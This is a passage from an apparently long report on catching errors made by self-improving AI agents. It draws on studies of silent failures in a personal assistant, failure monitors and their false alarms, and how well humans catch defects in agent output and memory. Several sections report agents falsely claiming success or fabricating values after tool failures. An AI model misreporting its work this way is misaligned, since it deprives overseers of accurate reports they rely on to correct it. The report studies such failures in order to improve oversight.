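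This calculation leaves out the days when nothing changes. In ordinary Seaquest runs, the agents' own checks went off 21% of the time, the outcome rule 5% and the general monitor 3%. For a company whose software rarely changes, these rates matter more than those in the table, and the general monitor looks considerably better. The choice also depends on the cost of an investigation. In the service-autoscaling replay, the general monitor was a better choice than the agent's checks as long as one repair session cost less than 3.7 days of the program's work.

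Monitors that look for individual failed tasks can also raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a monitor built entirely from records of successful runs by a customer-service agent. It measured how far the language model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it chose each action, were from those in successful runs. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of alarms would be genuine if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review. A company would then decide how many runs to read and start at the top of the list.

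Even the ranking was only moderately good. Given one failed and one successful run, the monitor gave the failed one the higher score 79% of the time. Counting the steps in each run achieved 72%. For failures with no error from any tool, which resemble wrong lessons most closely, the monitor's accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model usually does not have. The version that compared only the text of the runs reached 55%.

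Asking another language model whether a run succeeded may be worse still. The model Naagarajan and Streif tested labelled 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence scores ranked them no better than chance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that claim to have finished when they have not. In AppWorld, these false claims made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly report completion. Model judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge, though they first need labelled failures to learn from.

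Language models can detect changes more accurately when they have time to investigate. Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled records from its own programs and let it analyse them with code. It identified a change in all 120 runs from failing Seaquest programs and in none of the 80 ordinary runs. But in 57% of deployments of the autoscaling service, GLM-5.2 reported a change before one had happened. It was reading daily summaries without extended reasoning. A company could choose runs with a ranking that takes little compute, then have a capable model investigate them before a person does.

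### Silent failures in one running system

The researchers in these experiments knew which runs had failed, but in a company somebody has to discover the failures. Wu's study of a personal assistant gives some idea of how people find them.

The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs with models from eight providers, and sent its owner digests, analyses and alerts. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour. All 22 incidents happened within eight weeks, and none of the automated indicators showed a problem during that time. The table gives Wu's five classes.

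| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 events within other incidents | A text tool worked differently on the assistant's Mac than on the development machine and stopped a monitoring script for a week. |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, none of which was where the file had been installed, and ran without its filter for five days. |
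| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the message that reached the owner said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". |
| Errors turned into plausible content | 4 | A model presented error messages as industry news. |
| Omitted steps and blind instruments | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. |

The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. Those that stayed hidden longest were in places that no test covered, such as the operating system's permissions or differences between what the owner had configured and what was running. Complicated code was not the main reason they went unnoticed for so long.

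A person noticed about 70% of the incidents while reading the assistant's output, for example because a digest looked shallow or yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu turned this into a weekly half-hour of reading, with no programming allowed, and it kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. The setting was favourable, because the owner had built the system and the output was meant for him to read. People don't read a currency conversion that way, so controlled studies of human reviewers are a better guide to how many errors people catch. The comparison also understates how well the automated tests worked, because any problem they caught never became a silent incident.

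### How an error becomes a report

The platform crisis that Wu's assistant invented began with a single malformed character in text it had collected. The character caused a request to a language model to fail with an error. A logging function wrote the error message to the same channel as the program's results, so a later step saved it as one of them. The next model was told to look for patterns in the saved material, and it treated the error messages as a pattern.

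Each part of the chain worked as designed. The most important repair was a one-line code change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

In another incident, the assistant stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. This kind of failure doesn't always require a language model. When one weekly review failed, a backup script sent out leftover headings in its place and recorded the model as the author.

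An unreported failure can also put a wrong lesson into an agent's memory. If a task fails but the agent's report makes it look successful, the memory writer may record the agent's approach as one that works. Reporting tool failures accurately therefore protects the memory bank as well as the user.

Two experiments suggest that this part of the problem is easy to reduce. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools failed invented a value, or a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mainly when the tool's response did not indicate the failure, and adding one sentence on how to report failures cut the rate about tenfold. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tasks they could not complete, and people read all 3,600 responses. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses by default, 9.3% when simply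 told to be open about failures, and 0.8% when required to report the evidence in a fixed format.

A monitor outside the agent can enforce something similar. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a second language model compared the agent's claims with what its tools had returned and sent corrections, which reduced fabrication. None of this would have caught the problem with the office agent's exchange rates, because its tools returned real figures from a real claim and it reported them accurately.

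### Guards against yesterday's failure

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the assistant's existing checks could have caught them beforehand. The checks could not have fully caught any of them, though they could have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 of the 15, the problem was of a kind that no existing check covered. The checks added afterwards would block a recurrence, wholly or at least by half, in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

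The 0% is weak evidence of how many failures the checks prevented, because Wu counted only incidents that had already got past them. The 87% is the operators' own judgement of their repairs. Still, there is some evidence that written lessons alone did not prevent repeats. Two days after the operators fixed a missing import in one script, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. Wu records no repeats where the operators had turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole system, although some scans had been running for only a few weeks.

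Meanwhile, new kinds of silent failure appeared at a roughly constant rate. A company that adds a check after every incident should expect fewer repeat failures, but it has little reason to expect new kinds to appear less often.

Wu's study covers only one system, and no independent coder checked how the owner and Claude, his AI collaborator, classified the incidents. Claude also drafted the manuscript under his supervision. Readers can trace the counts to a public repository, but the explanations of each incident's cause depend on the judgement of the owner and Claude, who ran the system.

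The study also leaves out any failure that nobody had found by its end, so the longest may have gone undetected for much more than 60 days. *FailureAtlas* gives a possible example, in which a provider substitutes a cheaper model without changing the status codes, response times or error rates that most companies monitor. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides some broader evidence, confirming 170 silent failures in 1,030 records from seven agent systems. These were security faults in work that had passed its tests, and the researchers found them by searching for them deliberately.

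### Breaking the system on purpose

Sixty-seven of the assistant's checks had never worked, because the program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a file and their code was in another. For months the program ran them as empty checks and reported that they had all passed. The operators found the fault when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and no alarm followed.

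Wu now requires somebody to test every guard by introducing the violation it is supposed to detect, confirming that the alarm goes off, and then undoing the change. The operators also tried 16 ways of damaging the system at once, ten of them copied from past incidents. The guards caught all 16 only after the operators added some that the first attempt had shown were missing.

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, measured how much such tests can detect. They studied checks for a chat interface that must display an agent's messages correctly even when the network delivers them twice or in the wrong order. The usual way to validate a set of checks is to confirm that a correct version passes and a badly broken one fails. Their eleven checks met this standard, but all eleven still passed when the researchers removed only the part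 that discards duplicate messages, because another safeguard happened to discard the same duplicates.

They added a check for this fault and froze the set. A reader who had not seen the test inputs then proposed ten other faults, each a single change to the correct program. The checks caught five. Three of the missed faults made no difference on any test input. One ignored capitalization when comparing conversation names, and no two test names differed only in capitalization. The other two damaged internal records that the checks did not examine. Adding five test inputs, with no new kinds of check, caught all five missed faults. But the researchers designed these inputs after seeing which faults the checks had missed, so a new set of faults might well expose more gaps.

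The reader was trying to defeat the checks, and real faults may be easier or harder to catch than the ten the reader chose. The result is useful mainly because the checks had passed validation most companies would accept. Measuring how much of a system the tests run is not enough either. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found that tests could run nearly all of an agent system's parts and still miss many planted faults.

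### What to monitor when nobody can list the faults

A company that cannot predict its agent's wrong lessons can still monitor the results of the agent's work. The office agent's company can compare payments with what it owed, using records that the agent does not write. Acceptance by the expense form and high customer ratings are not enough. Broader measures, such as corrected payments, reopened claims and queries from suppliers, can reveal faults that nobody predicted. However, they arrive late, as the supplier's letter did, so they can only limit the damage.

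Unusual patterns in the agent's records can give an earlier warning. A monitor might count which pages the agent opens for each kind of task, how many steps it takes, which memory entries it retrieves and how often each check returns a verdict. When the office agent began taking rates from old claims, its visits to the rate page for foreign-currency claims would have dropped from one per claim to none. By counting page visits, the monitor could have flagged this on the second claim, before anyone knew that exchange rates were a problem.

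For a learning agent, however, the record of normal behavior goes out of date. Naagarajan and Streif found that their record did not work for a different agent, and an agent that rewrites its memory is always changing somewhat. If the company updates the record automatically, the agent's use of old exchange rates will count as normal within a few weeks. The company should rebuild the record only from tasks whose results somebody has verified. Real improvements, such as a faster way to complete a form, will also set off some alarms, so a departure from the record should move a task up the review list but not stop the agent by itself.

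Operators also need to check that their monitors work. In one of Wu's incidents, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system had denied it access. The tools the operators used to investigate were also denied access, and returned empty results that looked normal. A monitor should therefore record "could not look" separately from "found nothing". In another incident, the assistant's message gateway was down for nine hours and three separate alarms failed, so alarms should be sent by a route that does not depend on the system they report on.

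The agent can also disable the route accidentally. Wu's assistant once saved a note about a completed task in a file that the software reserved for its own control signals. For the next 13 hours, the software removed the text of every reply before it reached the user. An agent that writes to memory should not be able to write to the files that control its monitoring.

Once a month, and after any change to the monitors, somebody other than their designer should plant a few faults in a test copy of the system. These might include a claim with a rate from the wrong month or a tool that returns an empty page. The company should record how many of the faults raise an alarm and how long each alarm takes to reach a person who can act on it.

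## Reviewing the agent's work

A monitor can send a task to a person for review, but the person still has to find the errors. The key measure is the catch rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Two papers from 2026 give some idea of how often reviewers catch these errors. In one, people checked a coding agent's programs, and in the other they checked a web-browsing agent's answers. Neither agent had a memory bank, so the results apply to self-improving agents only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because an agent that has learned a wrong lesson also tends to produce work that looks finished and correct.

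### Code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave six short programming tasks to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. A coding agent wrote the code for each task. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it visibly failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements.

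Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could move on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers write that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no matching percentage. That figure would not mean much, because a comment told participants what was wrong and they could not continue until the checks passed.

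The average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up each member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Build a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
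| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

A second reviewer would help least with the defects that a single reviewer resolves least often. If two people worked independently at these rates, at least one would resolve the refund defect 94% of the time, but the back-to-back defect only 16% of the time. Across all six tasks, the rate would rise from 39% to about 59%.

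More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. A company choosing a reviewer should therefore put knowledge of the work ahead of experience with agents.

### Feeling careful and being careful

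Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people tend to confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully reviewers think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign of effective oversight. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to resolve the silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, but average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

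Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of this difference is the time it takes to fix a defect once it is found, so it doesn't establish that making reviewers slow down would help them find more. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), which could mean they were reading and thinking, but could also mean they were distracted. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart signals, and found no reliable marker of good review.

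### Where the reviews broke down

The most useful part of the study follows each of the 71 reviews to the point where it stopped.

| How far the review got | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
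| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 reviews, the participant did more than the required checks, but what they did was often the wrong thing, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

The refund defect shows that a better check needs both a test that triggers the error and a reviewer who notices it. Testing a cancelled charge addresses a real risk but doesn't reveal the defect, because the code handled cancellations properly. If the test instead uses a charge and an equal refund, the total should be zero, but the code gives a different number. Five reviews failed because the reviewer did not notice that the total was wrong.

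Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases (65%) where they had first examined a risk specific to the task, and in 2 of the other 31 (6%). Better programmers are probably more likely both to think of a targeted check and to understand its result, so the gap overstates what prompting people to run one would achieve.

Some participants also had the agent check its own work. One asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work if the reviewer knows what the tests cover. Otherwise, the agent may write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

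Participants' results improved from 10 of 36 defects in the first half of the session to 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do additional checking, but they recognised the defect in 54% of reviews, up from 31%. Seeing their earlier failures may have helped. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement, and the study had no group that practised without seeing its results.

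### How long a warning lasts

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". Another said they checked at first, decided the system was doing a good job, and then left it alone. The researchers therefore tested whether a visible failure makes people check the next task more carefully.

Over the whole session, a visible failure made no difference to how often participants resolved silent defects. They resolved 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The researchers then split the defects that came after a failure by how soon they followed it. Participants resolved 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after the failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

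If this is right, a single good result is enough to undo the warning. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since the two groups contain 13 resolved defects in total, while 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, a difference this large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14).

### Reading the agent's trace

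Programmers can check an agent's work by running the code again, but someone who asks an agent to find a price on the web has mostly its answer and a trace, the list of steps and screenshots the agent shows. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied such traces in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people in each, all employees of a large technology firm.

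In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, much as the office agent in the earlier example reused an old exchange rate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

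These error rates are for the person and agent together, so they don't measure how often people caught the agent's errors. They also depend on what counts as an error. For example, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three ways of summarising it on 12 people, eight of whom had also been in the first study. The three designs were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each figure comes from about 23 judgements, and each design was tested on different tasks, so the checklist may have scored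 highest because its tasks were easier.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface built around the checklist. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if it was confirmed, a yellow question mark if it was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface. The table gives the results, with counts calculated from the published averages.

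| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate was the same with both interfaces, at 13 of 24 (54%). The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary trace. Participants' confidence when they were wrong did change.

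All of these results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The researchers report that people found errors faster, but the 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from a large improvement to a slight slowdown. The rise in participants' confidence when they missed errors is the only effect whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). Participants had a browser and about five minutes per task, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

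The green ticks are the most likely cause of the added confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported in its trace that it was met. This was a fair imitation of a real product, and it meant the interface could present the agent's mistake as a confirmed fact.

### What research on automation adds

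Psychologists studied people who watch over machines long before language models existed. The classic paper, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), draws on experiments by others and is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Its central irony is that a company automates a job because the machine does it better, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little changes. This finding applies to someone watching an agent's live screen, but less to someone reviewing a finished task, who can stop, go back and look again. Half an hour is therefore not a good basis for a time limit on review sessions.

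Her observation that operators do not monitor a system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time applies better here. Psychologists call this complacency, and it can occur even when people are not tired. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. Dissanayake and colleagues report the same complacency in AI users, based on interviews. An agent that improves with experience may therefore get less careful reviews, although none of these studies followed reviewers for long enough to measure this.

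Bainbridge also describes making operators keep a log, an old way of forcing them to pay attention. It did not work well, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A compulsory "I have reviewed this" box has the same weakness.

Her remedy is that automatic systems should "fail obviously," because a good control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The office agent did something similar when it filled in a missing exchange rate. Stopping would have been better for an overseer.

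Reviewers may also lose their skill, because people lose knowledge that they do not use. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Similarly, an accounts manager could process a few claims by hand every week to stay in practice. The link between skill and resolved defects in the programming study makes it plausible that this would help, but neither paper tests it.

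### Looking for rare errors

In the programming study, one task in three had a silent defect, and in the third Magentic-UI study, half the answers were wrong. An agent that a company is willing to use will make mistakes far less often, and there is good evidence from another field that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

The evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment of this kind, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 such comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets are rare.

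They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a target from its surroundings (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before they report one (the criterion, c). With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the standard model gives

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 catches 84% of errors and raises a false alarm on 16% of correct work. If c rises to 1, the reviewer still distinguishes errors from correct work equally well but is less willing to object, so the catch rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2%.

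Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects.

How much of this applies to reviewing an agent is debatable. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares screening with vigilance experiments and points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. An agent's record does too. But the radiologist knows roughly what a tumour looks like and has it on the screen. In the programming study, 34 of the 43 unsuccessful reviews never produced any evidence of the defect, so a greater willingness to object would not have helped. It might have helped in the five where the evidence was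 on the screen and the participant did not recognise it.

The rarity of errors could still make reviewers miss more of them in another way. People searching for a target also decide when to give up, and a reviewer who has approved two hundred correct claims may stop before thinking of a way to test the next one. Judging by error frequency alone, the catch rates of 39% and 54% are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for routine office work. Higher stakes and better knowledge of the job could raise the rates. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and there is little evidence of how these opposing effects balance out in real work.

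Attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more rare targets. It used short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets, called catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

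Feedback can make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they were right, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Showing reviewers "no problems reported" after each approval might have the same effect. Participants in the programming study improved after a summary that included their failures, so it may be better to tell reviewers about the errors they missed.

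### Rules for a review screen

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide effective oversight into knowing what the system can do, observing what it does, having control over it, and intervening in time. They also argue that the people who build and deploy agents share the responsibility with the user. A better screen mostly helps with observation. The studies suggest four rules for designing one, and only the last has much direct support.

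The screen should show what the agent assumed, particularly where it could not find what it needed. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the interface that included such a list did not raise the rate at which participants caught errors, so the benefit so far is convenience and perhaps speed. For a learning agent, the list should come from the software's logs of pages opened and memory entries retrieved, because an agent that treats a wrong lesson as a fact will not report it as an assumption.

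The review prompt should also specify a test. A question such as "What was the official rate on the invoice date?" has an answer that can expose the error, whereas "Does this look right?" invites the general checking that failed in 23 reviews. The difference between 65% and 6% is the best reason to try this, but Dissanayake and colleagues only propose such prompts and gave none to their participants. The reviewer could also have to answer before seeing the agent's figure. Psychologists call this kind of device a cognitive forcing function, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest it for future work. Someone has to write each question in advance, so there will be none for errors that nobody foresaw.

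Contradictory evidence belongs next to the claim it contradicts. The pizza buyer would have had a better chance of noticing the mismatch if the trace's three items had appeared beside the two in the cart. The software should compare the agent's claims with evidence from a source that the agent did not write. The new Magentic-UI interface marked contradictions, but it relied on the agent's account, so an independent comparison remains untested. Until someone tests one, reviewers have some reason to distrust ticks. A screen could leave confirmed items unmarked and use colour only for what is unknown or contradictory.

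Finally, a company should not accept a reviewer's confidence or activity as proof of review. Most people who missed a defect were confident, nearly all reviewers did some extra checking, and a more polished interface seems to have made people more confident in their mistakes. Time spent is no better as a target, because a reviewer who knows about the target can leave the window open.

A company can instead measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding finished tasks with known errors to the review queue. Bainbridge warns against making the automation fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it, so reviewers should know that the company plants some errors and that these are not the agent's. The planted tasks must not lead to real payments or reach the memory bank. A precise estimate requires many planted tasks. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, their true catch rate could be from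 about 20% to 60%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%.

For the office agent's payment of 26,400 euros on a 30,000-dollar invoice, a screen that follows these rules might show this:

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Question, before the agent's figure appears | What is today's official rate from dollars to euros? |
| Requirement | Pay at the day's rate. Unconfirmed: the agent did not open the rate page. |
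| Assumption | The agent used a rate of 0.88 from an old expense claim, following a memory entry about claims. |
| Contradiction | The official rate is 0.92. At that rate the payment would be 27,600 euros, which is 1,200 more. |

People may also judge a result better when they see it in a form familiar from their work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents ran experiments with a human scientist. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at plots and asking whether the results made physical sense. In three experiments, the scientist caught 18%, 8% and 18% of the errors that were corrected. Errors that everyone missed are not counted. For an accounts manager, the equivalent of a plot might be a list of the month's payments with the exchange rate beside each one, where a rate of 0.88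 would stand out in a column of 0.92s.

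## Reviewing the agent's accumulated memory

A person who finds an old exchange rate in one payment can correct that payment, but the agent may use an old rate again if the lesson behind it is still in the memory bank. Finding the wrong entry itself would be better. We don't know how often people do that, because no published experiment appears to have planted wrong lessons in an agent's memory and counted how many of them people caught. The closest evidence comes from studies of screens for viewing and editing memory, which suggest that people seldom read an agent's memory unless prompted. In the one small study that came close to measuring a catch rate, people accepted the result without further checks in half of the cases where an AI tool had overlooked a conflict.

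### Memory that few people read

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents on several projects. Each developer brought a recent project and went through its conversation logs and stored memory with a researcher. Eleven said they rarely inspected individual entries, and ten typically checked memory only when a result went wrong. One opened the memory list of OpenAI's Codex during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many about how the agent had carried out old tasks.

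Many developers also write their own instructions for the agent in a text file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. As these files grew, 11 of the 12 developers rarely read them in full and could not tell which rules the agent was following. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but that only produces the agent's own account. When one developer asked an agent why it had ignored a rule, it apologised, promised to fix the problem and then repeated the mistake.

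People who don't program may not find the agent's memory. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave 15 regular AI users an invented personal situation to discuss with an assistant, then asked them to assume they did not want the assistant to keep the information. Only three found the memory-management screen on their own. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant deleted both the memory entries and the conversation to "cover my bases" and was still unsure whether the assistant could use the information. The study used the researchers' own web application, so people might do somewhat better with a product they know.

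According to Xu, Ding and colleagues, users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can switch memory off, review and delete saved information, or start a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. They have to choose the temporary chat before they start typing, so it doesn't help if they have already shared more than they meant to. Coding agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex also save memories automatically. The developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed could view their agent's stored memories, but nine said they could not see which ones it had selected for the current task.

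### Four chances to check an entry

Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync to show developers the agent's memory while the agent works. It adds checks at four moments, which they illustrate with a hypothetical developer adding a second payment service to an online shop.

Before the agent starts, MemoSync proposes changes to the memory bank and saves only those the developer approves. It suggests new entries from the conversation, each scoped to the session, the project or the developer's work in general. It also offers entries from other projects, rewritten to fit the new one, and flags entries that contradict or repeat each other or look out of date.

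Next, the developer sees which entries the agent is about to use and what it expects to use each one for. The developer can remove some, add others or ask in plain language for a different selection.

While the agent works, its messages cite the memory entries it is using. In the example, the agent writes that it is reading the order total from the customer's request, but the entry it cites requires the server to recalculate totals from stored prices. The developer notices the mismatch, stops the agent, types a correction and lets it continue.

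Afterwards, an audit of the whole exchange runs in a separate copy of the conversation. It records whether each entry was violated, shaped the work, did not apply or had no visible effect. This can reveal violations that the agent never mentioned. In the example, one rule requires prices to be stored as whole cents, but the agent entered 12.5 instead of 1250 for a charge of $12.50. The audit flags this, and the developer makes the rule compulsory for the next turn.

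These checks would give the office agent's company several chances to catch the exchange-rate lesson. The entry sounds sensible, so it would probably pass the approval step. The list of entries for the task and the citation beside the old rate are more promising, because both would show the accounts manager that the agent was applying a lesson about expense claims to a supplier's invoice.

The audit would not help, because it checks whether the agent followed its memory, and the office agent did follow the wrong lesson. The screen would show that the entry had shaped the work, which looks like success. The option to make an entry compulsory could even force the agent to use a wrong lesson it would otherwise have ignored.

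### MemoSync against automatic memory and a shared file

Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants, split into three groups of 44. Each participant worked with the same coding agent on two web applications, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, in two sessions each. The whole test took a median of 131 minutes.

The second group had automatic memory, which saved up to 50 entries without requiring approval. Participants could read a summary and request changes in the chat, but they could not edit single entries. The third group shared a plain text file with the agent, which both could edit.

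| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content alignment | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Monitoring accuracy for content | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Task score, share of the maximum | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times a participant looked at memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times a participant acted on memory | 25.3 | under 1 | under 1 |

After each session, the researchers showed participants every entry in memory and asked how closely it matched what they had wanted stored. Content alignment is the average rating, converted from a 1-to-5 scale to a percentage. MemoSync scored significantly higher than both alternatives.

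The result is less clear when an entry must also have the right scope. For each entry, with q as the rating, the combined score is

(q − 1)/4 × s

where s is 1 if the entry had the scope the participant wanted and 0 if it did not. An entry rated 4 therefore counts as 0.75 with the right scope and as nothing with the wrong one. MemoSync averaged 69.0% on this measure and the shared file 50.0%. MemoSync also scored higher than automatic memory, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.101). The two projects resembled each other so closely that a rule from one usually suited the other, which made this an easy test of scope. An agent that moves from expense claims to supplier invoices would face a harder one.

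Participants looked at memory nearly ten times as often with MemoSync as with automatic memory, yet reported no more effort. Statistical tests ruled out more than a medium-sized difference in workload, and there was no detected difference in the time people spent on the tasks. MemoSync showed participants the entries, so they didn't have to remember to look for them. But the 25 actions per person include clicking "approve", so they don't show how often anyone rejected an entry.

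MemoSync's higher task score is encouraging but hard to attribute to people reviewing accumulated memory, because the MemoSync group was already ahead in the first session, when there was little memory to review. The researchers suggest that the system picked out useful information from the first turn onward. It also made extra model calls before and after each turn, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of its parts. Automatic memory did no better than no memory in a rough comparison with the researchers' own trials, where the agent had scored about 50% of the maximum running alone without accumulated memory. The comparison is rough because participants had to put the assignment into their own words and the trials may have used different prompts.

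### Agreement is not accuracy

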